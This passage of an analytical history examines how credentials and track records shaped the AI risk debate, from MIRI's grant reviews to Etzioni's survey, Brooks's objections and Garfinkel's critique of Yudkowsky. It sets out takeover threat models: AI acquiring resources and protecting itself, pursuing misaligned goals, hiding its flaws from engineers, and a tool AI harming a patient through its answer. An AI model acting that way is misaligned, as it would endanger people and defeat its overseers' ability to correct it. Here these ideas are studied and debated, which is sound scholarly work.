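Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In a longer reply he agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He also agreed that it lacked impressive endorsements, and said that as far as he knew it hadn't tried very hard to get them. The institute had focused on building a community because it had never had enough money or enough interested mathematicians to form a serious research team.

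Muehlhauser disputed Karnofsky's test of rationality, however, arguing that rationality, as psychologists define it, only weakly predicts success. Karnofsky answered that he believed it was a strong predictor among well-educated people with no pressing material needs. Muehlhauser had a point, because wealth would be an odd qualification for proving theorems about AI. But the institute claimed a general skill and planned to teach it, so Karnofsky could reasonably ask what its staff had achieved with it.

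Muehlhauser was harsher about the institute's management in the comments under Karnofsky's post. He listed recent improvements, including a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, and said they all came straight from the book *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He had no management experience and taught himself the job. He said he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had dealt with it before and doing what they said. Yudkowsky said he had never claimed to be good at managing people and had kept trying to find others to do it.

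Yudkowsky conceded much less about tool AI. He argued that a tool would need the same specialists as an agent, because someone must still work out what its mathematics would do in the real world. To show how a tool could go wrong, he borrowed a reader's example in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

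This can happen only if the program chooses its answers partly by their effect on the person reading them, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do. Yudkowsky responded that people often couldn't check a superintelligent program's plans for themselves, so it would have to explain them, and its programmers would have to specify what counts as a good explanation. He thought the danger would return at that step. He also pointed out that much software already acts without asking anyone, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mix or trade shares within microseconds.

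Yudkowsky answered the charge of neglect by listing eminent AI researchers, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who hadn't seen tool AI as the obvious solution either. This was a fair use of authority, since he was claiming only that the idea wasn't obvious. He also said that judging which AI designs are safer requires skills that take years to build, and that people who haven't studied the subject don't realise what they are missing. He denied that this was an argument from authority. Critics say much the same about him, that he hasn't studied machine learning enough to realise what he is missing.

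The replies didn't persuade Karnofsky to recommend the institute. He thanked both men for their thoughtful answers. Muehlhauser had listed the Sequences, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and the Singularity Summit as achievements, and Karnofsky said these were enjoyable but not enough.

In 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, made technical research its main activity. It ran workshops for mathematicians and computer scientists. A November 2012 workshop produced work on probability and logic that Paul Christiano, a researcher in theoretical computer science, later developed. In an October 2013 conversation with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook, according to the transcript from Open Philanthropy (2013). Over the next few years MIRI produced more technical papers, only some of which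 were peer reviewed. Karnofsky's critique was not the only reason for these changes, since Muehlhauser had begun reforming the institute before it appeared.

### The 2016 review

By 2016 MIRI had enough technical papers for specialists to judge, and Open Philanthropy, with Karnofsky as its executive director, was considering a grant. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute, so it asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, and MIRI chose five.

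| Work | Status at the time | Outside reviewers | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Published in conference proceedings | 1 | Technically impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Unpublished draft | 2 | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Finished paper | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Finished paper | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
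| Logical induction | Not yet written up | 0 | No outside verdict |

Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers, and also used four of its own technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. Two of the advisers read each of the four written works. The advisers assessed both MIRI's progress and whether its research would reduce the risks from AI, while Open Philanthropy wanted the outside academics mainly to help assess progress. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans.

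Some of the evaluators had ties to MIRI. Christiano had collaborated with it, and Dewey had once been a research associate there. The unfavourable verdict is more credible because both might have been expected to favour MIRI, and because it also drew on outside academics, not only on people who already worked on AI risk.

Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was the paper on HOL, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer. The paper's outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and its advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. The advisers also broadly agreed that the research was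 especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

One outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" described MIRI's researchers as "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer had read the paper and looked at two or three others, and was objecting to the problems the researchers had chosen, though the remark sounds like a challenge to their credentials. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI chose such problems deliberately. It expected to add more by working on questions that didn't suit the established methods of computer science, and hoped that some were neglected rather than especially hard. Soares also accepted several criticisms. When another reviewer was not very impressed by "Inductive Coherence", Soares agreed that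 neither it nor the paper on online learning was particularly compelling on its own.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they discussed the work for much longer than they had time to. If that was true, their verdict was little evidence of the research's quality. But people who had done mediocre work would have had the same reason to make that prediction. Soares hoped that outsiders would find MIRI's choice of problems easier to judge as it built a record of solving them or failing to.

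The review provides even less evidence about Yudkowsky's own ability, because he wasn't an author of any of the four written works, although Soares co-wrote two of them. It tested whether an institute founded by a self-taught man could produce good mathematics, mostly with researchers hired later. According to the review, the institute could produce competent work and at least one impressive paper, but not enough to make a strong case for a large grant.

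The review also could not establish whether MIRI's warnings about AI were correct. The papers dealt with logic and probability, and their theorems would hold even if superintelligence turned out to be harmless. A weak paper about safe reasoning is likewise little evidence that AI is safe. Open Philanthropy went into the review already considering AI risk an outstanding cause for donors, but doubting whether MIRI's research would reduce that risk.

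Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, about a quarter of its annual budget, and rejected a larger option of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date. Open Philanthropy thought it could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year. It admitted that few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longer than its other advisers, was also the most optimistic about the work. It credited MIRI with explaining the problem of giving AI systems the right goals when few others were paying attention, as early as 2001. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that this alone deserved some support.

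Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and that only one of its staff, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning. It believed that safety research works best alongside the development of leading AI systems, so these gaps were directly relevant to whether MIRI's research would be useful. Like Karnofsky in 2012, it didn't object to anyone's lack of a degree.

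### Logical induction and the larger grant of 2017

The fifth result, logical induction, which no outsider had reviewed in 2016, did more for MIRI's reputation than the other four. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or disproved. A sensible person would give each possible value of an uncomputed digit of pi a probability of about 10%, but the standard rules of probability don't allow this. They require certainty about everything that follows from the axioms of mathematics, including the digit's value. MIRI's researchers wanted probabilities that respect the logical relations between claims and also learn from patterns, such as the even spread of pi's known digits. According to Soares, simple methods for achieving each aim separately turned out to be hard to combine. "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues released in September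 2016, solves this by treating probabilities as prices in an imaginary market, where a contract pays $1 if a claim is true. The method sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept charging 30 cents for contracts that a late digit is 5, a trader could sell them repeatedly and profit as people computed the digits, so the price has to move towards 10 cents.

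The method is far too slow to use in a real AI system. MIRI wanted to understand what good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty would look like, and Soares thought this would make advanced AI easier to design safely. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted that this kind of research would matter much in practice, and the quality of the theorem did not resolve that doubt.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the previous one, and Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its main reason was a very positive review of the logical induction work by an unnamed machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and both the machine learning community in general and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered the reviewer outstanding. Open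 Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. It had also made several more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

One enthusiastic review is limited evidence, particularly after several lukewarm ones, because a funder that keeps consulting experts will probably find one who likes the work eventually. In MIRI's favour, the reviewer was judging a newer result that the outside academics had not seen. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make a comparable grant based on such a review alone, and its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it had become more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable.

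The reviewer's credentials clearly influenced the decision. Open Philanthropy had struggled to judge the quality of MIRI's work itself, so it gave considerable weight to someone other specialists respected, as Goldman's novice might. Other donors had less information, since they didn't know who the reviewer was or what the review said in detail.

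## AI researchers' objections to Bostrom, Hawking and Musk, 2014 to 2018

Open Philanthropy asked specialists to read MIRI's papers before judging them. Scrutiny of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was much more public. The book reached a large general audience, and famous people gave similar warnings. AI researchers responded in magazines and interviews, where they often discussed who was giving the warnings as well as whether the warnings were right.

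### The book and the famous people who shared its concern

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that once machines are as good as people at designing AI, they might improve themselves so quickly that one system gains an overwhelming lead over everyone else. He thinks almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so the system's intelligence wouldn't guarantee decent goals. He also argues that most goals would give a system reason to acquire resources and protect itself, which would tend to bring it into conflict with people. He calls this instrumental convergence. People might try to control such a system by limiting what it can do or by shaping its goals, but he sees serious problems with both. Because he thinks people may get only one attempt, he wants them to start on the problem long before anyone can build the system.

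AI researchers had reason to respond to Bostrom, because his argument depends partly on claims about their own subject, such as how fast a machine could improve itself, and much better-known people were now saying similar things. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes a timeline of these warnings. In April 2014 three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published one with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whose textbook discusses Yudkowsky. In October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, guessed that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and he later gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial.

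*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a paper on teaching ethics to AI students, calls Bostrom's book "highly influential" and quotes Musk and Bill Gates as examples of the concern that followed it. Gates, more cautious than Musk, expected machines to do many useful jobs first and to become worryingly intelligent a few decades later. The paper treats a runaway superintelligence as a low-probability problem with extremely high stakes.

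### Alexander's list of worried researchers

Journalists soon began to contrast the famous people who worried about AI with the researchers who built it. *Popular Science* reported that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence. The website Fusion profiled Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and Baidu, and described Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, quoted both articles in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) and complained that such pieces kept citing the same few sceptics.

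He also complained that skeptics kept raising the standard for whose concern counted. When he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him to come back once anyone believed in it besides "random Internet crackpots". After Gates, Hawking and Musk said they were concerned, people told him that real experts in the field still weren't. So he listed ten living researchers who were, along with the computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Each living researcher had to be a full professor at a good school with many highly cited papers, or a well-respected scientist in industry. The list included Russell, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

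Different people may have made the two demands, but anyone who made both in turn was moving the goalposts. It was still reasonable to ask for specialists, since Hawking's agreement was never strong evidence about machine learning. Karnofsky had a similar reason for asking MIRI for more impressive endorsements in 2012.

Alexander's list refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried, but it doesn't show how common the worry was. He chose people who had made strong statements about a near-term singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence), extreme risk from AI, or both. He therefore included Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected robots to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. He also included Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher whose quoted remark on the danger was only that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable".

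A reader objected in the comments that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, so it isn't surprising that some AI researchers believe in it. Alexander replied that people could distrust worried researchers as biased, as long as they didn't also distrust worried outsiders as ignorant. Otherwise, he said, "you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another commenter replied that both groups might be untrustworthy for different reasons. That is possible, but someone who believes it can't appeal to the experts on either side and has to examine the arguments.

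Alexander thought the two camps were closer than the press suggested and differed mostly over when to start preparing. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI lab, was probably the most vocal sceptic. He had warned in 2013 that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades", which explains why researchers disliked frightening predictions as much as rosy ones. But he also said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising needed thought and precautionary measures. Eric Horvitz, a leading researcher at Microsoft, thought the stakes justified some work even if the chance was small.

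He was more critical of how well the sceptics knew the argument. One expert quoted in the press had said superintelligence wasn't a big risk because "smart computers won't create their own goals". That doesn't address Bostrom's concern, which is that a machine would pursue a goal people gave it. Even an AI expert can make this mistake if he hasn't read Bostrom's book.

### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to measure the balance of opinion among established researchers, which could not be judged from Alexander's list. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, the American association for AI research, sent an anonymous survey question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. Fellows are recognized for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence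 and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Eighty fellows, or 41%, answered Etzioni's survey. He published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AI Impacts lists the article under a milder headline, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also objected that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers, and he printed an anonymous fellow's comment likening Bostrom to Donald Trump.

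Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom's case also did not depend on an early date. He had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, and he thought researchers in his own surveys gave too little probability to late dates. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known worried researchers among the experts who supposedly saw no threat.

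Dafoe and Russell added that a danger can be worth working on even if it is decades away, as with climate change. They rejected Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions ignore the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors. They replied that engineers who study nuclear meltdowns aren't ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. They also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called energy from atoms "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but it is only one case, and people are less likely to remember when experts correctly dismissed an idea.

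Dafoe and Russell had a better answer in one of Bostrom's surveys, which did include a question about danger. They reported that more than half of the highly cited researchers who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI had summarised the results less alarmingly in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, an article for the World Economic Forum in December 2014. He reported that the researchers' average probability for an existential catastrophe was 8%, and that the outcome they considered most likely was "on balance good", at 40%. The two summaries are compatible because the 15% includes bad outcomes far short of catastrophe. Researchers who took the danger seriously may also have been more likely to respond. Even so, an average of 8% is hard to reconcile with Etzioni's headline.

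Etzioni's survey does support the narrower conclusion that few of the fellows who answered thought superintelligence was near, since 92.5% of them did not expect it within 25 years. The 20 who answered "never" are the best evidence for Etzioni's side, because they had no reason to fear superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. The views of the 113 fellows who didn't answer are unknown.

The other 54 sceptical-looking answers are much harder to interpret, because "more than 25 years" could mean 30 years or 500. A fellow who thought there was a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 should also have chosen that answer, although most people would want to prepare for a 30% chance of something so dangerous. Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. That would also have been wrong, since expecting something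 isn't the same as thinking it inevitable.

In his November 2016 response, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He still maintained that scientists should assess such risks with data and that his survey had provided some. The apology was deserved, because the comparison gave readers no reason to reject anything in the book. But he did not correct the misreading of the survey, which was the more serious fault because readers could easily discount an anonymous insult but would probably trust a percentage.

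### Brooks on people who don't work in AI

Rodney Brooks, a longtime MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, challenged the credentials of people worried about AI more directly than Etzioni did. In a July 2017 TechCrunch interview, quoted at length in the blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again*, he said that Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees and others who call AI an existential threat "don't work in AI themselves". He said people who do work in AI know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. At a robotics event at MIT that month, Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, also objected to stoking fears about a dystopian future, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* (2017).

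Brooks also had an explanation for the outsiders' mistake. When a person does something very well, we can reasonably assume that they are competent at related things. He thought people wrongly judged machines in the same way, so when they saw DeepMind's AlphaGo beat champions at the board game Go, they concluded that it could do just about anything. Spectators may not know, as practitioners do, that a machine's skill at one task doesn't imply competence at others. This justifies distrusting an outsider who infers from one impressive demonstration that general intelligence is close.

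But the interviewer pointed out that Musk was worried about the intelligence of future machines, not current ones. Brooks replied by asking what behaviour Musk wanted to regulate now. That was a fair challenge to Musk's proposal, but it didn't answer the interviewer's point about future machines. If AI is hard to build, dangerous AI will probably take longer to arrive, but we can infer little from that about how it would behave.

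Brooks was also wrong about the worriers as a group. Hawking had published his warning with Russell, and Alexander's list had been online for two years. But Brooks was right about some individuals. Rees agreed with him about Hawking, although Rees had helped to found a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risks, including AI. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *The Myth of Stephen Hawking*, Rees wrote that Hawking's comments "attracted exaggerated attention even on topics where he had no special expertise", and gave intelligent machines as one example.

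Brooks had given fuller reasons in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), where he complained of "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". He wrote that a deep learning system could label a picture as a cat without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and that a Roomba could clean a house without knowing that houses or people exist. He thought an AI would need intentions and a deep understanding of people before it could be malevolent, and that this would most likely take centuries. With spectacular luck, he thought, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years.

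A month later, Muehlhauser repeated the advocates' point that a machine could wipe people out without malice, in an article for the World Economic Forum. He later kept a list of published replies to critics, in which he labelled two of the critics' mistakes "Malevolence confusion".

Brooks's claim about centuries also conflicts with evidence in his own article. He cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions didn't differ from other people's. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. If so, his own estimate was also a guess, and his experience gave him little advantage in predicting the date.

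Brooks made better objections in a long essay published in September 2017 (Brooks 2017). He distinguished malevolent AI from AI with misaligned values, in which a very capable machine pursues a goal that people don't share. The usual example is a machine told to make paper clips that converts all the matter it can reach into them. Brooks thought no such program could exist, because a machine clever enough to subvert human society would also understand that it was causing problems for the people who had set its goal.

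An advocate can accept that the machine would understand people's wishes but deny that it would care about them, just as a burglar knows that the householder objects. But Brooks also argued that technology wouldn't develop in this way. Engineers work with a long series of imperfect machines and would presumably notice and correct a tendency to ignore people's wishes before any machine became powerful. Whether they would get the chance depends on how gradually AI improves and whether a flawed system could hide its flaws, and this is the real disagreement between Brooks and Bostrom. Brooks's experience of building robots is relevant here, although he had spent his career on machines that couldn't deceive anyone.

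Brooks also called it a "vain hope" to prove mathematically that an AI's goals match people's, since large teams can't even prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. Karnofsky had raised a similar doubt about safety proofs in 2012, but he concluded that a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous however carefully people checked it. Brooks was less worried because people had lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. That comparison is reassuring only if future machines, like horses, can't outwit their owners on anything important.

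Brooks faced a version of the credential challenge himself. When he debated the dangers of AI, people told him he didn't understand how powerful the machines would be. He wrote of this response, "That is not an argument." He was right, and the same objection applies to telling Hawking that he doesn't work in AI.

In this essay Brooks admitted that some of the people worried about AI were researchers. He quoted one without naming him, and suggested that such people promoted an intellectually interesting problem as an urgent one. This was a complaint about their motives rather than their knowledge of the field.

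### Musk's disputes with Zuckerberg and Pinker

Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had a cruder version of this dispute in the same month as Brooks's interview. When a viewer mentioned Musk's fear of AI during a live broadcast, Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and didn't understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he called "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed the subject with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited". Zuckerberg then mentioned that a Facebook AI paper had won an award at a leading computer vision conference, which Fortune (2017) took as a hint that he understood more than Musk had said.

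Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg was an AI researcher, though both employed many, and Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015. Facebook's computer vision award was good evidence that the company had capable researchers, but not that Zuckerberg understood the risks of superintelligence, which have little to do with computer vision. Musk's tweet contained no argument. Zuckerberg at least made a claim that people could discuss, that doomsday talk does harm, but whether it is true doesn't depend on what either man knew about AI.

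In February 2018 Musk made the same charge against the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who had dismissed his warnings. Morris (2018) reports in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* that Musk was alarmed that "even Pinker" didn't understand the difference between narrow AI, such as the software in a car, and general AI. This time Musk gave a reason. He argued that general AI would have vastly more computing power and an open-ended goal, so the safety of a self-driving car would tell us little about it. He was now dismissing a critic for not knowing the subject, as AI researchers had dismissed him.

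### Famous names and government policy

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the sociologist Vassilis Galanos argued that Hawking and Musk had far more influence than their knowledge of AI justified. He traced the public warnings of 2014 to 2018 through the press and into government policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. He called the people who gave these warnings "expanding experts", and said that their expertise in other fields was undeniable but their knowledge of AI was questionable. The idea is close to Ballantyne's epistemic trespassing, except that Galanos was interested in how audiences responded. He concluded that AI experts were largely absent from these debates and recommended that policymakers include them.

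Russell, Etzioni and Brooks, all AI experts, had spoken in public by then, but they attracted less attention than Hawking. Brooks's interview is a small example. He named Hawking as someone who warned about AI without working in it, and didn't mention Russell. Anyone who knew the 2014 warning only as Hawking's would have thought it came from an outsider, so his fame drew attention to the warning but also made it easier to dismiss.

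Galanos's study is evidence about why governments paid attention to the warnings, but it can't show whether they were right to. An official might take up a sound warning only because a famous physicist gave it. Including more specialists wouldn't necessarily make the debate more accurate, either. For a doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK. They said hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than the research could deliver, but many admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to get funding.

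### What happened to the forecasts

No system met Bostrom's definition in the first ten years covered by Etzioni's question, which ended in March 2026, so the fellows were right not to expect one by then. It is too early to judge the rest of their answers, because the 25-year period runs until 2041. It is also too early to judge the surveys by Bostrom and a colleague, in which researchers on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

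Researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. In another survey from the period, they expected it to take about 80 years to automate AI research, which they rated the hardest occupation on the list, but 125 years to automate all human jobs. Slate Star Codex asked what job could take up the other 45 years, and suspected that the phrasing had swayed the respondents or that they had misunderstood the question. Later surveys of AI researchers have generally given earlier dates.

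Some of Brooks's claims are easier to check. He wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Language models now write, explain and correct much longer programs. They can also explain why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, though Brooks could say that this isn't the kind of understanding he meant. He had described the systems of 2014 and 2017 accurately, but his experience of how hard they were to build was a poor guide to how quickly they would improve. He half expected this, since in the 2017 essay he quoted Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and said he should probably be wary of it.

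Brooks is still sceptical about robots. In a September 2025 essay, he called Musk's vision of humanoid robot assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). He has built robots for decades, so his experience counts for more on this question than it did on superintelligence.

Legg's predictions were bolder than those of most researchers on Alexander's list. He predicted an AI boom around 2020 followed by a decade of rapid progress, and human-level AI in the mid-2020s. He was roughly right about the boom. People still dispute whether AI has reached human level, and Legg had said that many wouldn't accept it when it happened, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong.

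Bostrom and Muehlhauser were more cautious than Legg and the average surveyed researcher about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 that he and Bostrom expected it later than AI scientists tended to, and that their case for starting work didn't assume it would probably arrive within 20 years. If it arrives before the end of 2034, they will have predicted it too late, whereas their critics complained that they predicted it too early.

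## Forecasting records as a substitute for credentials

Someone without a degree can still build a forecasting record. If an advocate has made predictions about AI, readers can check how they turned out and use that to decide how far to trust the next one. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, and Karnofsky asked MIRI for demonstrated competence for similar reasons. The method is attractive in disputes about credentials because it applies equally to a professor and a school dropout.

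Judging people by their forecasts works best when each prediction has a date, a probability and a clear test of whether it came true. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36. The scorer also has to count all of a person's predictions, or a fair sample of them. The best-known attempt to judge Yudkowsky this way failed to meet most of these conditions, as its author partly admitted.

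### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote in a LessWrong post, usually called "Death with Dignity", that humanity would almost certainly not survive advanced AI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought many readers were adopting this view because Yudkowsky held it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

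Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He also thought some people dismissed Yudkowsky too readily for his lack of traditional credentials. His complaint was that Yudkowsky habitually made dramatic claims with too much confidence, and he gave six examples, five of which concern technology or risk.

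| Date | Yudkowsky's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would probably arrive by 2010 | Did not happen |
| 2001 | His institute's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Did not happen |
| 2008 | A small team with a few insights and little computing power could build an AI that would rapidly overtake everyone | Leading systems have needed enormous computing power; the rapid jump is unresolved |
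| Early 2010s | The chance of doom from AI was around 50%, and the arguments for the danger were close to decisive | Unresolved; Garfinkel saw large gaps in the arguments |
| 2016 | "Coherence arguments" give strong support to worries about AI | Disputed |

The sixth example was that Yudkowsky had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken these mistakes into account.

The nanotechnology prediction is the closest parallel to what Yudkowsky says now. He expected machines that could build things atom by atom, thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain, and wanted superintelligence to arrive first. Garfinkel understood this to be much of the reason for founding the institute, which at first set out to build superintelligence. In 2001 the institute also said that Flare, its planned programming language, would be able to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Gwern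 Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, replied to Garfinkel that Flare was a ludicrous idea and that almost no effort had gone into it.

The coherence arguments are harder to score. They start from a theorem that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways will act as if maximising the expected value of something. Yudkowsky put such an argument near the foundation of his case in a 2016 talk. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that consistency alone doesn't show that an intelligent system will pursue goals in the dangerous sense. But he later commented under Garfinkel's post that the talk might have been a compressed version of a better argument, in which people build AI to achieve things and therefore give it goals.

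Only two of Garfinkel's six examples are dated forecasts that clearly failed, and Yudkowsky made both by his early twenties. The rest are mostly judgements about how strong an argument was. A reader who disagrees with Garfinkel about those arguments has no reason to count the judgements as errors.

### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel had labelled his examples of Yudkowsky's bad predictions "cherry-picked" from the start, and said a fuller survey would surely give a better impression. His central thesis was that the bad predictions at least cancelled out the reasons for deferring to Yudkowsky, who had spent longer on AI risk than almost anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel had done little to show this, and after several days of argument he conceded that it would be fair to regard the thesis as "importantly under-supported".

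He also regretted not explaining how he chose the examples. A few years earlier he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. He came away thinking that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. When he wrote the post, he used the examples that came to mind first. He then realised he couldn't defend the claim that they were representative, so he dropped it and added warnings.

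This matters because he took his examples from a search that had already led him to his conclusion. If a critic lists the five worst of someone's 200 predictions, readers learn that the person made at least five bad predictions, but they can't tell how good the other 195 were. One commenter pointed out that even the claim about "each stage" lacked support, since both clear failures came from the same early period.

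Garfinkel still stood by the claim that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He said he would tone down or drop the example about coherence arguments.

### Youth, silence and overconfidence

The most detailed reply compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad high-school essay. Its writer said he could find worse opinions from every leading figure in effective altruism if he went back far enough, and that Yudkowsky's were available only because Yudkowsky had written them down. On his website, Yudkowsky also tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

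Garfinkel rejected the comparison because very few teenagers decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. He is right that doing so is more informative than writing an essay. Disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record, although it makes a repeat less likely if they have understood what went wrong. Yudkowsky had written a long series of essays about his early mistakes, but Garfinkel read them as mainly about why Yudkowsky took so long to see the danger of AI. The essays do little to explain why he was so sure about dates.

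Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had a deeper objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record. A method that counts only failures will favour people who avoid large claims. Ngo preferred to correct for the overconfidence and then take Yudkowsky's general outlook seriously. In his view, deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and exact probabilities matter much less.

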